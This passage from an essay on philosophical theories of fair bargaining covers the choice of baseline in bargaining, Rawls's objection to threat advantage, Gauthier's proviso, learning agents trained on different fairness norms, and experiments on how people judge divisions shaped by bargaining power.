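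Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, reports the related criticism that Binmore's version of the original position lets status influence the principles of justice through the weights and the status quo, even though Rawls designed the original position to prevent this. Ślepowroński also questions whether a habit that evolved for sharing food in small groups can guide the reform of a modern society, as Binmore hopes.

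### Justice as mutual advantage

Other philosophers defend the step from stability to fairness as a moral claim. Vanderschraaf's *Strategic Justice* argues that justice consists of conventions, which he defines as equilibrium solutions to problems that have several equilibria. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) lists the conditions that such a system must meet. The conditions are that people's interests conflict, that everyone who contributes does better than if nobody followed the rules, and that people can expect restraint from others if they follow the rules and can expect to lose it if they break them.

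These conditions make the third premise more plausible. B complies as part of an exchange in which A also holds back from things it could otherwise do. If B wants to keep the benefits of A's restraint while refusing to restrain itself, A has a legitimate complaint. But the conditions don't determine how much each side should get, because all three divisions in the demand game could meet them.

Vanderschraaf's *Strategic Justice* defends the egalitarian solution, although *Convention, correlation and consistency* (2021) finds potential weaknesses in his case for it. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, notes that the book's last pages add a condition to exclude equilibria that are not "genuinely just", but finds little explanation of why justice would need this condition if it is simply mutual advantage. Weithman (2021) argues that another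 of Vanderschraaf's conditions, on the baseline for measuring people's gains, is plausible only if we already accept some principles of justice. If so, even this theory needs moral principles that don't come from stability.

A more common criticism is that justice as mutual advantage gives nothing to people who can't contribute, such as those with severe disabilities from birth. Vanderschraaf answers with a game that repeats indefinitely. In each round, some people are providers, who produce a good and decide how much of it to share. Others are active recipients, who can destroy the good if they dislike the offer, or inactive recipients, who can do nothing. Roles change at random, so everyone will sometimes be inactive. Everyone therefore does better if providers always share half than if they share only with people who can retaliate.

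The rule is also self-enforcing. A provider who offers less than half to an innocent person becomes guilty. Others then offer the guilty provider nothing and reject any offer the provider makes, however generous. The game shows that self-interested people can have a stable norm of sharing with those who are temporarily helpless.

Eriksson objects that this reason for sharing disappears if people can identify those who will always be inactive. A provider who will never be in that position gains nothing from a rule that protects only people who are. A norm could still require providers to share with these people, but a norm that excludes them could also be stable. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* argues that Vanderschraaf's game proves a mutual-advantage theory can protect vulnerable people, but that whether it does depends on circumstances.

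Sugden offers a different reply on behalf of the philosopher David Hume, whose account of justice Vanderschraaf builds on. Hume thought that humanity obliges us to help people in need, and that this duty can be as strict as a duty of justice. Vulnerable people would then have a claim to help that doesn't depend on their bargaining power. This makes the theory's implications less harsh, but it also means that a stable and mutually beneficial division can be wrong.

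### A minimum for the weaker side

In *Minimal Morality* (2018), Michael Moehler tries to derive a more attractive principle from prudence alone. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, explain that the principle is meant for people who disagree deeply about morality and would resort to violence if they couldn't settle a conflict. It first gives each party enough to meet its basic needs, if there are enough disputed goods to do so, and then divides the rest according to bargaining power, as the Nash solution would.

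Suppose d = (4, 0) and each party needs at least 2 units to live. The Nash solution gives (7, 3). Moehler's principle raises B's starting point to 2, so the parties bargain from (4, 2) and reach (6, 4). Moehler justifies the change on grounds of stability. People who can't meet their needs have an incentive to take what they can by force, so a peace that leaves them in need won't last. If he is right, stability rules out some of the worst divisions without any appeal to fairness.

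Messina and Wiens rebuilt the argument as a repeated game in which two parties must choose the same principle or fight. They can choose from three principles: give one side everything, give the other side everything, or use Moehler's principle. Suppose fighting destroys 4 of the 10 units and leaves each side with 3. Neither side would agree to get nothing, so Moehler's principle is the only stable choice of the three. But an equal split would also be stable if we added it, because each side would get 5, more than the 3 it would get by fighting.

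The principle can also fail when power is very unequal. If A could take 9 units by fighting and leave B with nothing, guaranteeing B 2 units would leave A with at most 8, and a purely self-interested A would fight. Moehler avoids such cases by assuming that even the weakest party could kill the strongest, and that prudent people prefer peace on almost any terms. Messina and Wiens conclude that Moehler can keep the principle but can't justify it by prudence alone, because a successful argument for it needs assumptions that go beyond the standard idea of rationality.

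### Whether fairness needs stability

Defenders of these theories can point out, more simply, that an unstable division won't last, however fair it is. If d = (6, 1) and a designer programs A to accept an equal split, A loses a unit every time it makes a deal. Once A is free to learn, it will stop accepting the split, so a theory of fairness that recommends such a division gives the parties a rule they won't follow.

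Critics can accept all of this, because it makes stability only a necessary condition for a fair norm that people can live by, and the original argument works only if stability is sufficient. Which divisions are stable can also change. A law, a penalty or a change in A's fallback could make the equal split stable, so someone who thinks that split is fair has a reason to look for such changes.

The agents' preferences also matter. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell simulates learners who can demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 of 10 units and get nothing if a deal fails. Some care only about their own share, while others also dislike inequality. In one version, agents who dislike inequality subtract a quarter of the gap between the two shares, so they value a 2.5 share at only 1.25 when their partner gets 7.5. Types that earn more units become more common over the generations, and the agents who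 dislike inequality take over the population under a wide range of assumptions. Agents who prefer fairness can therefore survive competition with selfish ones, although Torsell's result covers only agents whose fallbacks are both 0.

### Agents trained on different principles

Designers who all want fairness may still choose different stable norms. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when agents trained on different norms meet. It used a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. Suppose the payoffs are 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and 0 each if they choose differently. Both concerts are payoff-stable. A designer who wants the highest total would choose Bach, and one who wants the worse-off agent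 to get as much as possible would choose Stravinsky. The Nash solution is to toss a coin, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

Stastny and colleagues also built a grid game with two kinds of coin. Both agents had to step on the first kind together to collect it, and one of them benefited more. Only one agent could collect the other kind. The agents' combined reward was highest if they always took the shared coins, but an agent that cared about inequality would sometimes let its worse-off partner take a coin alone. For comparison, the researchers used a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an older coin game, each with one obvious way to cooperate.

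Some agents learned with LOLA, the early shaping method. Others used a form of tit-for-tat that learns to maximise a chosen measure of welfare and punishes partners that depart from it. The researchers used two measures for this method, the total payoff and the total minus a penalty for inequality. They scored each pair on both measures, from 0 for no cooperation to 1 for the best result, and kept the higher score so that agents didn't lose points for following one fair principle instead of the other.

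In the comparison games, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than those trained together if they followed the same principle, and much worse if they followed different ones. In the asymmetric coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's different principle for cheating and punished it. The result is weaker for LOLA in that game because nearly all LOLA agents had learned similar, fairly equal divisions.

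The stability of each norm helps explain the failure. If A and B follow different norms, A would do at least as well by switching to B's, provided B doesn't switch too, because A's part in B's norm is the best reply to B's part. The same is true of B.

Stastny and colleagues then made some agents flexible. When such an agent noticed that its partner was following a different principle, it picked again from a list of acceptable ones, and it punished only real defection. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no principle in common. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one always ends up with the stubborn agent's principle, so refusing to consider alternatives gives an agent bargaining power.

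These agents were small by today's standards, and they knew each other's rewards. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained in 2026 could adapt to their partners, but they played a symmetric game, in which different ideas of a fair division could not conflict.

### Self-play payoffs as a test of norms

A designer could test a norm by having copies of an agent follow it with each other, and approve it if they earn good payoffs and none can gain by departing from it. The test would catch faults such as leaving some of the 10 units unclaimed or giving an agent less than its fallback.

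To see whether the test also measures fairness, suppose A and B do the same work, have the same needs and always produce 10 units together. B's fallback is 0, and we change only A's.

| A's fallback | Divisions that pass | Division that lasts longest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6–4, 5–5, 4–6 | 5–5 |
| 3 | 6–4, 5–5, 4–6 | 6–4 |
| 5.5 | 6–4 | 6–4 |

When A's fallback is 5.5, A prefers no deal to taking 5, so the equal split no longer passes. The approved norm has changed even though nobody works harder or needs more than before.

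A moral realist thinks that some divisions are fair or unfair whatever anyone would agree to. If fairness here depends on work and need, the realist will conclude that 5–5 is fair in every row and that the test measures bargaining power. The test may still show which fair norms would need outside support to survive. A realist could also decide that A deserves compensation for the 5.5 units it gives up by cooperating, but that would be a moral judgement about sacrifice, which can't be derived from the payoffs.

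A contractarian, who thinks fair terms are those each party has reason to accept, would expect the change in the last row. A has no reason to accept 5 when it can get 5.5 alone, so nobody can justify the equal split to A. In the first two rows, A and B could both accept any of the three divisions, so the contractarian needs a theory of bargaining to choose among them. The contractarian also has to decide whether A's fallback should count at all. If A took its 5.5 units from B, B has a reason to reject the starting point, even though A's payoffs are the same.

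## Which starting point a fair bargain may use

A contractarian who doubts that A's fallback should count needs a way to tell which fallbacks should. A baseline would provide one. It is the no-agreement position from which a moral theory allows a fair bargain to start, and it may differ from the actual fallback. Philosophers have argued about baselines since Richard Braithwaite's 1954 lecture at Cambridge.

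### Matthew and Luke

Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, describes two neighbours who disturb each other with their music. Matthew plays jazz on the trumpet and Luke plays classical piano. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what each kind of evening is worth to them, with each man's best evening at 1 and his worst at 0:

| What happens | Luke | Matthew |
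|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Both men would most like to play alone, and both would rather listen to the other than sit in silence. They differ over the last two rows, because Luke likes it least when both play at once, while Matthew prefers that to silence.

Braithwaite assumes that without an agreement both will play, which gives Luke 0 and Matthew 1/9. The efficient agreements have them take turns, so they only need to settle how many evenings each gets. Braithwaite gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. On that schedule Luke averages about 0.70 more than if both played, and Matthew about 0.58 more. Braithwaite treats these gains as equal because his method of comparing the two men's scales equates 6 points for Luke with 5 for Matthew.

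Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the din less. If we swap his values for both playing and silence, making them 0 and 1/9, Braithwaite's method gives him 22 evenings to Luke's 21. Other solutions favour him more than Braithwaite's does. From the original starting point, he gets 7 evenings in 11 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which for two people matches the rule David Gauthier defends, and 13 in 14 under the Nash solution.

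Each man would do worse by carrying out his threat than by listening. If Luke is certain to play, Matthew would get 2/9 by listening and only 1/9 by playing too. If Matthew is certain to play, Luke would get 1/2 by listening and nothing by playing too.

### Rawls on threat advantage

In *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls, 1958), John Rawls attacks Braithwaite's result by changing the instruments in the example. Suppose Matthew plays the drums, Luke plays violin sonatas, and Matthew doesn't care whether Luke plays. Luke has nothing to threaten Matthew with, so on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for Matthew to play as often as he likes. Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong. He accepts that game theory may describe how self-interested people behave, but denies that anyone can work out what is fair by taking people's preferences and positions as given.

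In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) gives a more general reason. Principles of justice have to rank people's competing claims, and people accept these principles to avoid settling claims by force and cunning. Trial by combat ranks claims by who wins, so it doesn't qualify. The ranking must rest on relevant facts about people that don't depend on their social position or their ability to intimidate. "To each according to his threat advantage" fails this test, so Rawls doesn't count it as a conception of justice.

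In Rawls's view, Braithwaite's analysis lacks a morally acceptable status quo. He supplies one with the original position, where someone who might turn out to be either neighbour has no reason to favour the one who tolerates noise. If the people in that position can't agree on any principles, everyone is left to pursue their own interests. They can't use this outcome as a threat, because they don't know who would do well out of it.

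Rawls's claim is plausible but hard to explain. Employers and workers regularly settle wages by comparing their alternatives, and few people would call every such wage unjust. The idea of mutual advantage also poses a challenge. If morality is meant to benefit everyone, a strong party may seem to need a larger share, since otherwise it could do better without the rules.

This challenge supports a weaker conclusion than it appears to. When d = (4, 0), mutual advantage requires that A get at least 4 of the 10 units, but it does not require the 7 that A gets under the Nash solution.

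### What the payoffs leave out

Rawls cites the economist Amartya Sen, who found a similar fault in Nash's solution. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen describes workers who accept subhuman wages at a time of unemployment because they may starve without a contract. Suppose an employer could get 6 units without a worker, and the worker would get nothing without the job. If they produce 10 together, the Nash solution is (8, 2). Each gains 2 over their fallback, but 2 units may be too little for the worker to live on.

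An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a starker case, in which a debtor sells himself into slavery. Both he and the buyer might gain from the sale, but morality and the law forbid it.

In *The Mismarriage of Bargaining Theory and Distributive Justice* (1986), John Roemer traces the fault to the welfarism of Nash's definition, which counts only payoffs and leaves out facts such as ownership and need. Roemer argues that this also makes the axioms stronger than they look. An axiom requiring that nobody lose when the possible payoffs grow seems reasonable if they grow because there are more goods to share. But because the axiom mentions only payoffs, it also applies when they grow because one party's tastes have changed, and the requirement is much less obvious in that case.

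Defenders of bargaining theory can reply that the missing facts belong in the starting point. If Sen's worker has a right to a minimum of 3 units, the bargain should start from (6, 3), which raises the wage from 2 to 3.5. This keeps Nash's mathematics, but 3 of the 3.5 units now come from the theory of rights rather than the bargain.

### Five possible baselines

In the earlier case, A and B share 10 units and would each get 2 if they parted peacefully, but A can threaten sabotage that would leave A with 1 and B with −3.

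If the bargain starts from the actual threats, the division is (7, 3). The parties don't have to agree about morality first to use this baseline, and a deal that ignores real power may not last. But this baseline rewards A for being able to do damage. A could increase its supposedly fair share by buying a better weapon, and B would then have a reason to buy one too.

Peaceful non-cooperation removes that incentive and restores (5, 5), but it is hard to define when people's ordinary activities interfere with each other. If each musician does what he would do living alone, both play every evening and Matthew regains his advantage. If each instead makes his best reply to the other, one plays and the other listens, but either could be the one playing. Defining peaceful non-cooperation therefore requires deciding whether playing the trumpet at home counts as peaceful, which is already a question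 about rights.

Communities have rules about noise, and most cases are easier than this one. But nobody coerces the workers in Sen's example, so this baseline leaves their wage unchanged.

Another possible starting point is what each party would have if they had never met. B would then have 2, so A can't use the sabotage and the division is again (5, 5). But when the parties compete for something, it may be impossible to give them both what they would have alone. Each musician would play every evening and get 1, which they can't both do. The hot-dog vendors in Kalai and Kalai's example would make $600 and $200 if each had the town to himself. That totals $800, which is $120 more than the two can make together.

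We could treat these payoffs as an ideal and share the shortfall equally, which would give the vendors $540 and $140. For the musicians, with Braithwaite's exchange rate between their scales, Matthew gets 28 evenings to Luke's 15, even more than before, because he loses more than Luke does from an evening of listening. This is odd, since he now gains from being sensitive when he gained from being tolerant under Braithwaite's baseline.

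Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) uses a more selective baseline. Gauthier wants to show that rational people would agree to moral constraints and keep to them. Their bargain has to start from a position that satisfies a proviso adapted from John Locke's theory of property. Under the proviso, nobody may better their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's. One person worsens another's position by leaving them with less than they would have had in the first person's absence. Gauthier makes an exception for people who are only avoiding a loss to themselves. The proviso rules out A's sabotage because it would leave B with −3 instead of 2, and A threatens it only to get a better deal. The baseline returns to (2, 2) and the division to (5, 5).

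Whether Matthew may play depends on whether he gains through Luke's discomfort. He would play every evening even if Luke lived elsewhere, so Luke's discomfort is a side effect of his playing. But if he plays on an evening when he would rather listen, to make Luke give in, he gains through that discomfort. The same tune on the same evening can therefore be allowed or forbidden, depending on why he plays it.

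A powerful party might accept this limit because a bargain made under coercion may not last. Gauthier imagines masters who free their slaves in return for continued voluntary service. The slaves agree only to escape the whip, so they have no reason to keep their word once that threat is gone.

People who would refuse to keep such a bargain can still be good partners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gauthier's "constrained maximisers", who do their part in a fair and mutually beneficial outcome if they expect the others to do theirs, and otherwise pursue their own interests. If enough people are like this and can recognise one another, A needs to offer fair terms to get their cooperation.

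Critics doubt that people can reliably recognise each other's dispositions. A master who can keep ruling by force also does not need voluntary service. The proviso then looks like a moral premise in a theory that was supposed to derive morality from self-interest, and Gauthier's defenders may do better to accept it as one.

### Rights and equal starting points

A moral theory can also set the baseline directly by giving people rights. Studtmann tries to answer Rawls this way in *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* (2025). In this account, rational agents first follow a moral rule that combines Kantian duty with utilitarian concern for others, and choose maximal disagreement points as their rights. Studtmann argues that this equalises bargaining power and fits Rawls's first principle of justice, which gives everyone the same basic liberties.

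The agents then divide the surplus by what Studtmann calls the Kantian solution. He proves that it satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives (under another name) and a strong form of monotonicity. This solution isn't always feasible, so he offers it as an ideal that practical rules such as Nash's can approach. No feasible rule could satisfy all five axioms, because Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies the first four, and it isn't monotonic.

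Giving A and B equal formal rights doesn't make their actual alternatives equal. At d = (6, 1), A would still reject (5, 5) unless someone stopped it or made up the difference. Supporters of equal baselines can answer that most rights need outside enforcement.

In his later work, Rawls measures mutual advantage from an equal division of income and wealth rather than from people's present holdings, which may reflect past injustice and the bargaining advantages it produced (Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). He concludes that a society should choose the arrangement best for its least advantaged members, a rule he calls the difference principle.

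Otsuka argues that the equal starting point doesn't lead to this conclusion by itself. Suppose that under taxes high enough to keep incomes equal, two groups get 3 each, because nobody has much reason to produce more. A lower tax rate would give them 6 and 5, and a still lower one 10 and 4. Both groups do better under either lower rate than under equality. Rawls imagines the groups starting from equality and lowering the tax for as long as both gain, which takes them to 6 and 5.

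But nothing requires them to consider the rates in that order. They could compare (10, 4) with equality directly, find that both groups gain, and then refuse to move to (6, 5) because the move would make the first group worse off. Rawls therefore needs a further reason to prefer (6, 5). Otsuka thinks this reason should depend on whether particular people are worse off than they could have been.

This problem doesn't arise when A and B divide a fixed 10 units, because an equal division already uses up the total. The choice of baseline then has a large effect, as three cases show. In the first, A can sabotage B. In the other two, d = (4, 0) because A has a side job worth 4, which it either found by luck or took from B by force. Each entry shares the surplus equally:

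| Baseline | A can sabotage B | A found its side job | A took its side job from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual threats | 7, 3 | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Peaceful non-cooperation | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Never having met | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 3, 7 |
| Gauthier's proviso | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 3, 7 |
| Equal fallbacks | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Starting from peaceful non-cooperation lets A keep the benefit of a past theft as long as A behaves well from now on. Equal fallbacks have the opposite weakness, since they don't give B back the advantage that A took.

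### Luck, talent and numbers set by a designer

Gauthier's proviso allows (7, 3) in the middle column because A harmed nobody by finding a job. Someone who objects to rewarding luck could treat the fallback only as a minimum share, which gives (5, 5).

A can reasonably reply that cooperation creates 6 units beyond what the two would have separately, and that it needs both of them. At (5, 5), A gains 1 unit and B gains 5. If the job was rightfully A's, it is hard to see why B should get nearly all the benefit of working together. The argument for (7, 3) is therefore fairly strong when A has a good claim to its fallback, and the dispute is about what gives someone such a claim.

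The two sides disagree most clearly about talent. Gauthier lets people bring their natural abilities to the bargain, since they would have had them without ever meeting the other party. Rawls hides people's intelligence and strength from them in the original position, because he thinks principles of justice shouldn't depend on who happened to be born with these traits. Many fallbacks also reflect both talent and effort. If A can earn 4 alone partly because it practised for years, equalising the fallbacks removes the advantage it gained from practice as well as the advantage it owes to luck.

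Among artificial agents, the 4 may be just a number a designer wrote into the environment as A's reward for a failed deal. A didn't earn it but harmed nobody to get it, so the proviso gives no reason to remove it. But if the designer had written 0, the Nash solution would have been (5, 5).

Whether (7, 3) is defensible here should depend on what A's fallback of 4 stands for. If A is a machine that would otherwise do a job worth 4 to its owner, the owner gives up that value when A works with B. If the 4 is a placeholder, or a value that happened to make training run smoothly, nobody gives up anything, and 2 of A's 7 units come from an arbitrary setting. The proviso treats these two cases alike because it concerns only gains made at another's expense, so a designer who wants a fair division has to justify the fallbacks separately.

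### Refusing unfair offers

B can try to enforce a baseline by refusing offers that depart from it. Suppose d = (2, 2), B thinks (5, 5) is fair, and A makes a final demand for 7. If B refuses, it gets 2 instead of 3, while A gets 2 instead of 7. If A knows B will refuse, it does better by asking for 5.

A strict policy of this kind is wasteful when people honestly disagree about what is fair. If A believes that it deserves 5.5 and B refuses anything above 5, both end up with 2. B can avoid most of this waste by accepting unfair offers some of the time, just rarely enough that A gains nothing by making them. If B accepts a demand for 7 with probability p, A expects

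7p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 5p,

which is 5 when p is 0.6. By accepting slightly less than 60 percent of the time, B makes the demand worse for A than an equal split. B's own average falls from 3 to about 2.6. Against a demand for 5.5, B can accept about 86 percent of the time, so a small disagreement rarely ruins the deal.

B loses much more from this policy when A has a good fallback. If d = (4, 0), A expects 4 + 3p from demanding 7, so B has to refuse two thirds of the time to remove A's reason for demanding it. B's average then falls from 3 to 1. If A's fallback is above 5, A won't accept an equal split however often B refuses. Refusal therefore works worst for the parties with the weakest positions, who would gain the most from a different baseline.

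B loses something each time it refuses, so it also needs a commitment, such as a fixed policy. The commitment works only if A knows the policy or has time to learn it, which may not be the case if A meets B only once.

Ignoring threats works in a similar way. If A knows that B will never give in to a threat of sabotage, A can get 5 by cooperating on equal terms or 1 by carrying out the threat, so a self-interested A will cooperate. If A doesn't believe B, or has committed itself to carrying out the threat, B gets −3 instead of the 3 it could have had by giving in.

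The calculation changes again when other people are watching. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortioner with twenty targets, who may want one of them to resist, because punishing the resister in public deters the other nineteen from resisting. With the sabotage payoffs, A would get 1 from the resister, 4 less than from an equal split, but would gain 2 from each of the others, or 38 in total. If all twenty refused, A would lose 4 each time it carried out the threat and gain nothing. Ignoring threats is therefore much safer when the whole group does it than it is for the first member who tries.

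B also needs a baseline to know which demands to treat as threats. A might ask for 7 because it can sabotage B or because it has a job to go to, and its offer may be the same in both cases. If A has the job but B treats the demand as a threat and refuses, A takes the job and B gets nothing.

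## Whether people judge divisions shaped by power to be fair

Gauthier's proviso lets A keep the benefit of a job it found by luck, while a theory of equal fallbacks does not. Psychologists have recently tested what people with no stake in a bargain think about such cases. If most people approve of divisions that follow bargaining power, their approval might be evidence that these divisions are fair, including those that learning agents settle on.

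### The ring and the watch

Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) recruited 3,025 people in the United States for the five experiments in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, and published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get both back, one of them has to go down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has the weaker bargaining position because he loses more if they can't agree.

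Participants rated how morally appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to go down, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate). Half rated a request by Sam, and half rated the same request by Frank. The average rating was 62 for Sam's request and 39 for Frank's. Across seven such stories, the average was 60 for the stronger party's request and 42 for the weaker party's, a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

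The gap varied a lot between stories. It was widest, at 73 to 30, in the story where two colleagues had to close a deal that would earn one of them a $100,000 bonus. In the story where rain threatened two paintings, one that had taken months and one that had taken half an hour, the gap was 53 to 49, which could be chance.

A second experiment asked about flatly refusing to do the unpleasant job, which left the other person to do it. Sam's refusal averaged 59 and Frank's 32, and across all seven stories the averages were 53 and 32. Participants in a fourth experiment also thought worse of the weaker party's character for refusing.

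The size of the advantage had little effect on the ratings. In the third experiment, Frank had lost either a bracelet from his wife, a gold chain from his wife or his wedding ring, and ratings of his refusal averaged 31.5, 29.6 and 31.3 respectively. Raising the colleague's bonus from $1,000 to $100,000 lowered the rating of his refusal only from 25 to 21.

Only one person can go down the well, so once Frank's position is weak enough that he should be the one, making it weaker can't change who goes. This result is therefore compatible with the idea that people judge by bargaining power, even though bargaining solutions generally give the stronger party more as its advantage grows.

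### Power or a larger gain

Participants may not have been thinking about power at all. Suppose the ring is worth 10 to Frank, the watch is worth 2 to Sam, and going down the well costs either of them 1. Their gains over losing both items are then as follows:

| Who goes down | Frank's gain | Sam's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Sam | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Under the Nash solution, Frank goes down. A simple preference for more equal gains gives the same result, since the gap between the two men's gains is 7 if Frank goes and 9 if Sam goes. Someone who thinks whoever benefits most should do the work will side with Sam without considering what either man could hold out for.

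Le Pargneux and Cushman find it plausible that many participants used this shortcut, but point out that it can still benefit the powerful. For example, a professor could reason that a graduate student has more to gain from publishing their joint paper and should therefore handle the tedious submission. Le Pargneux and Cushman think the utilitarian explanation, that participants were trying to maximise total welfare, is unlikely, but they can't rule it out.

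The fifth experiment used five new stories and varied the parties' alternatives instead of what was at stake. One part was about requests and the other about refusals. In one story, two businessmen can close a deal only if one of them spends a day travelling to the other's office. Brian could make a similar deal with someone else, but George has no suitable alternative. Across the five stories, requests averaged 54.5 from the stronger party and 51.9 from the weaker, and refusals averaged 40.9 from the stronger party and 31.9 from the weaker.

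These effects are smaller than the earlier ones, especially for requests, which suggests that some of the original gap came from what each person stood to gain. But the evidence is mixed, because one of the original seven stories, about two men sharing a cab, also varied alternatives, and the stronger man's request averaged 63 and the weaker man's 48.

### Bargains and donations

Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked participants for the morally best split of a fixed amount of money between two parties, one of them better off. In one study the parties negotiated through a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and in another they could trade with a third party. Participants overwhelmingly favoured the advantaged party, and standard bargaining models predicted their answers closely. When the money was a donation,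 participants instead favoured the disadvantaged party or an equal split.

*How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, a preprint of this work, reports 887 participants. *Hard bargains and even splits* extends the comparison to 6,304 people in nine countries and finds the same reversal.

People in these studies therefore seem to have cared whether the division needed both parties' consent, rather than simply siding with whoever was stronger. If A and B must agree on how to share 10 units and d = (4, 0), A gives up its 4 by agreeing. A does not give up the 4 when a donor is handing out the 10 units, so there the 4 mainly shows that A needs help less than B does.

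### Judging one's own bargain

All of these participants were judging other people's bargains. People bargaining for themselves have a reason to see their own share as fair, and laboratory games suggest that many do. In earlier research that Le Pargneux and Cushman review, players with more power demand more, keep more, and tend to form self-serving views of what is fair. Weaker players sometimes adjust their views against their own interests. In an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval, both sides considered some unequal divisions fair when they favoured the stronger player.

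Negotiators also overestimate how fair their own positions are and how much others will agree with them, according to research cited in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* (Mullen and Bauman, 2026). A strong party's sincere belief that it deserves 7 of the 10 units is therefore poor evidence that it does. Approval from outsiders or the weaker party is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

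### How far real agreements move

When people bargain over real money, a better fallback helps them less than theory predicts. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. Before each bargain, participants spent five minutes using a key to turn strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15p to their fallback. One member of each pair had shorter strings, so the fallbacks usually differed. Both players saw both fallbacks before bargaining.

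Some pairs played the Nash demand game, with one simultaneous demand each. Others had about two minutes to send each other proposals and could accept any they received. In both formats, the Nash solution gives a player £1 more when their own fallback rises by £1 and their partner's falls by £1. Anbarci and Feltovich estimated how much more players really got in the pairs that reached agreement:

| | Neither fallback above £5 | One fallback above £5 |
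|---|---|---|
| One demand each | 25p | 72p |
| Two minutes of proposals | 68p | 87p |

Only the 87p figure was statistically compatible with the full £1. Equal splits explain much of the shortfall. When neither fallback exceeded £5, 54 percent of agreements in the demand game and 42 percent of those in the freer format were exactly 50–50. When one player would have lost money by accepting £5, these shares fell to 5 and 8 percent.

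People may hold back because they think equality is fair, or because an equal split is easy for two people to settle on when they can't talk. Anbarci and Feltovich take no position on which explanation is right. The difference between the two formats suggests that coordination matters, since views about fairness alone would not easily explain why two minutes of proposals move players from 25p to 68p.

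Earning the fallback seems to have made little difference. In an earlier experiment by the same economists, with random fallbacks, players responded about 40 percent as much as theory predicts in the demand game and 60 percent as much in the freer format. A later experiment by Feltovich compared earned and random fallbacks directly and found a small but significant increase in players' response when they had earned them.

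Bargainers often settle for an equal split, while observers' fairness judgments closely follow bargaining models. Both findings can be true because the tasks differ, but together they give a reason not to infer people's views about fairness directly from the deals they make.

### What the judgments are evidence of

Suppose agents with d = (4, 0) learn to divide 10 units as 7 and 3, and a panel of people calls this fair. A defender of bargaining accounts can treat the panel's approval as evidence that the division is fair. Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and colleagues argue that moral judgment approximates the agreements people would reach if they negotiated, and the experiments largely fit this view. Moral philosophers also routinely test theories against judgments about cases, as Rawls did when he objected to Braithwaite's solution for the two musicians. If people in nine countries think a better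 fallback justifies a larger share, those who hold a theory that implies otherwise need to explain the conflict.

Le Pargneux and Cushman say their results are harder to explain on accounts like Gauthier's, which limit the advantages people can bring to a bargain. But Gauthier's proviso would let Sam keep his advantage, since Sam did nothing to Frank's ring. The results also do not test Rawls's objection to threat advantage, because nobody in the stories makes a threat. Le Pargneux and Cushman themselves expect people to condemn extortion.

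People grow up in societies where stronger parties usually get more, so they may also approve of divisions shaped by power because they have learned to see the usual result as the right one. Binmore compares our sense of fairness to the routines we use for driving a car, which are mostly unconscious. If he is right, people may not be able to tell whether they endorse a division or are just used to it.

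An experiment reported in *Focal Points and Bargaining* shows how quickly people can come to see the division they have settled on as fair. Players of a demand game, who would all get nothing if they failed to agree, first went through training that steered each group towards one of four bargaining solutions. They then played the game many times with one another. Afterwards, the division a group had settled on predicted very well what its median member called fair.

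If existing power has shaped people's judgments in this way, their agreement with a learned norm is weak evidence that it is fair. Suppose people approve of fair norms 90 percent of the time, but also approve of unfair norms 80 percent of the time when those norms follow bargaining power. Someone who initially thought a 7–3 division was as likely to be fair as unfair should then raise the probability that it is fair from 50 to only about 53 percent after learning that the panel approved. If people approved of such unfair norms just 30 percent of the time, the probability would rise to 75 percent. Asking more people doesn't help much if they all learned what is fair from the same society.

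Le Pargneux and Cushman suggest that moral judgments that are lenient towards the strong and strict towards the weak may help unequal norms emerge and persist. Mullen and Bauman argue that a complete theory of moral judgment must also address whether existing distributions and power hierarchies are just.

The origin of a judgment doesn't show that it is false, though. Preferences for equality have a history too, and Binmore traces them to hunter-gatherers who needed insurance against bad luck. The reversal in the donation studies also counts against the idea that people have merely learned that the strong get more, since they should then have favoured the strong there as well. Their judgments could still reflect custom, because people could have absorbed one set of customs for markets and another for charity.

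### Evidence that could separate the explanations

One test would first hide the fallbacks from the judges. They would learn that A and B did the same work and together produced 10 units, and would probably choose a 5–5 division. If they switched to 7–3 after learning that d = (4, 0), we could conclude little from the switch alone, because a defender of bargaining would say they had learned something relevant to fairness, while a critic would say they had learned who was powerful.

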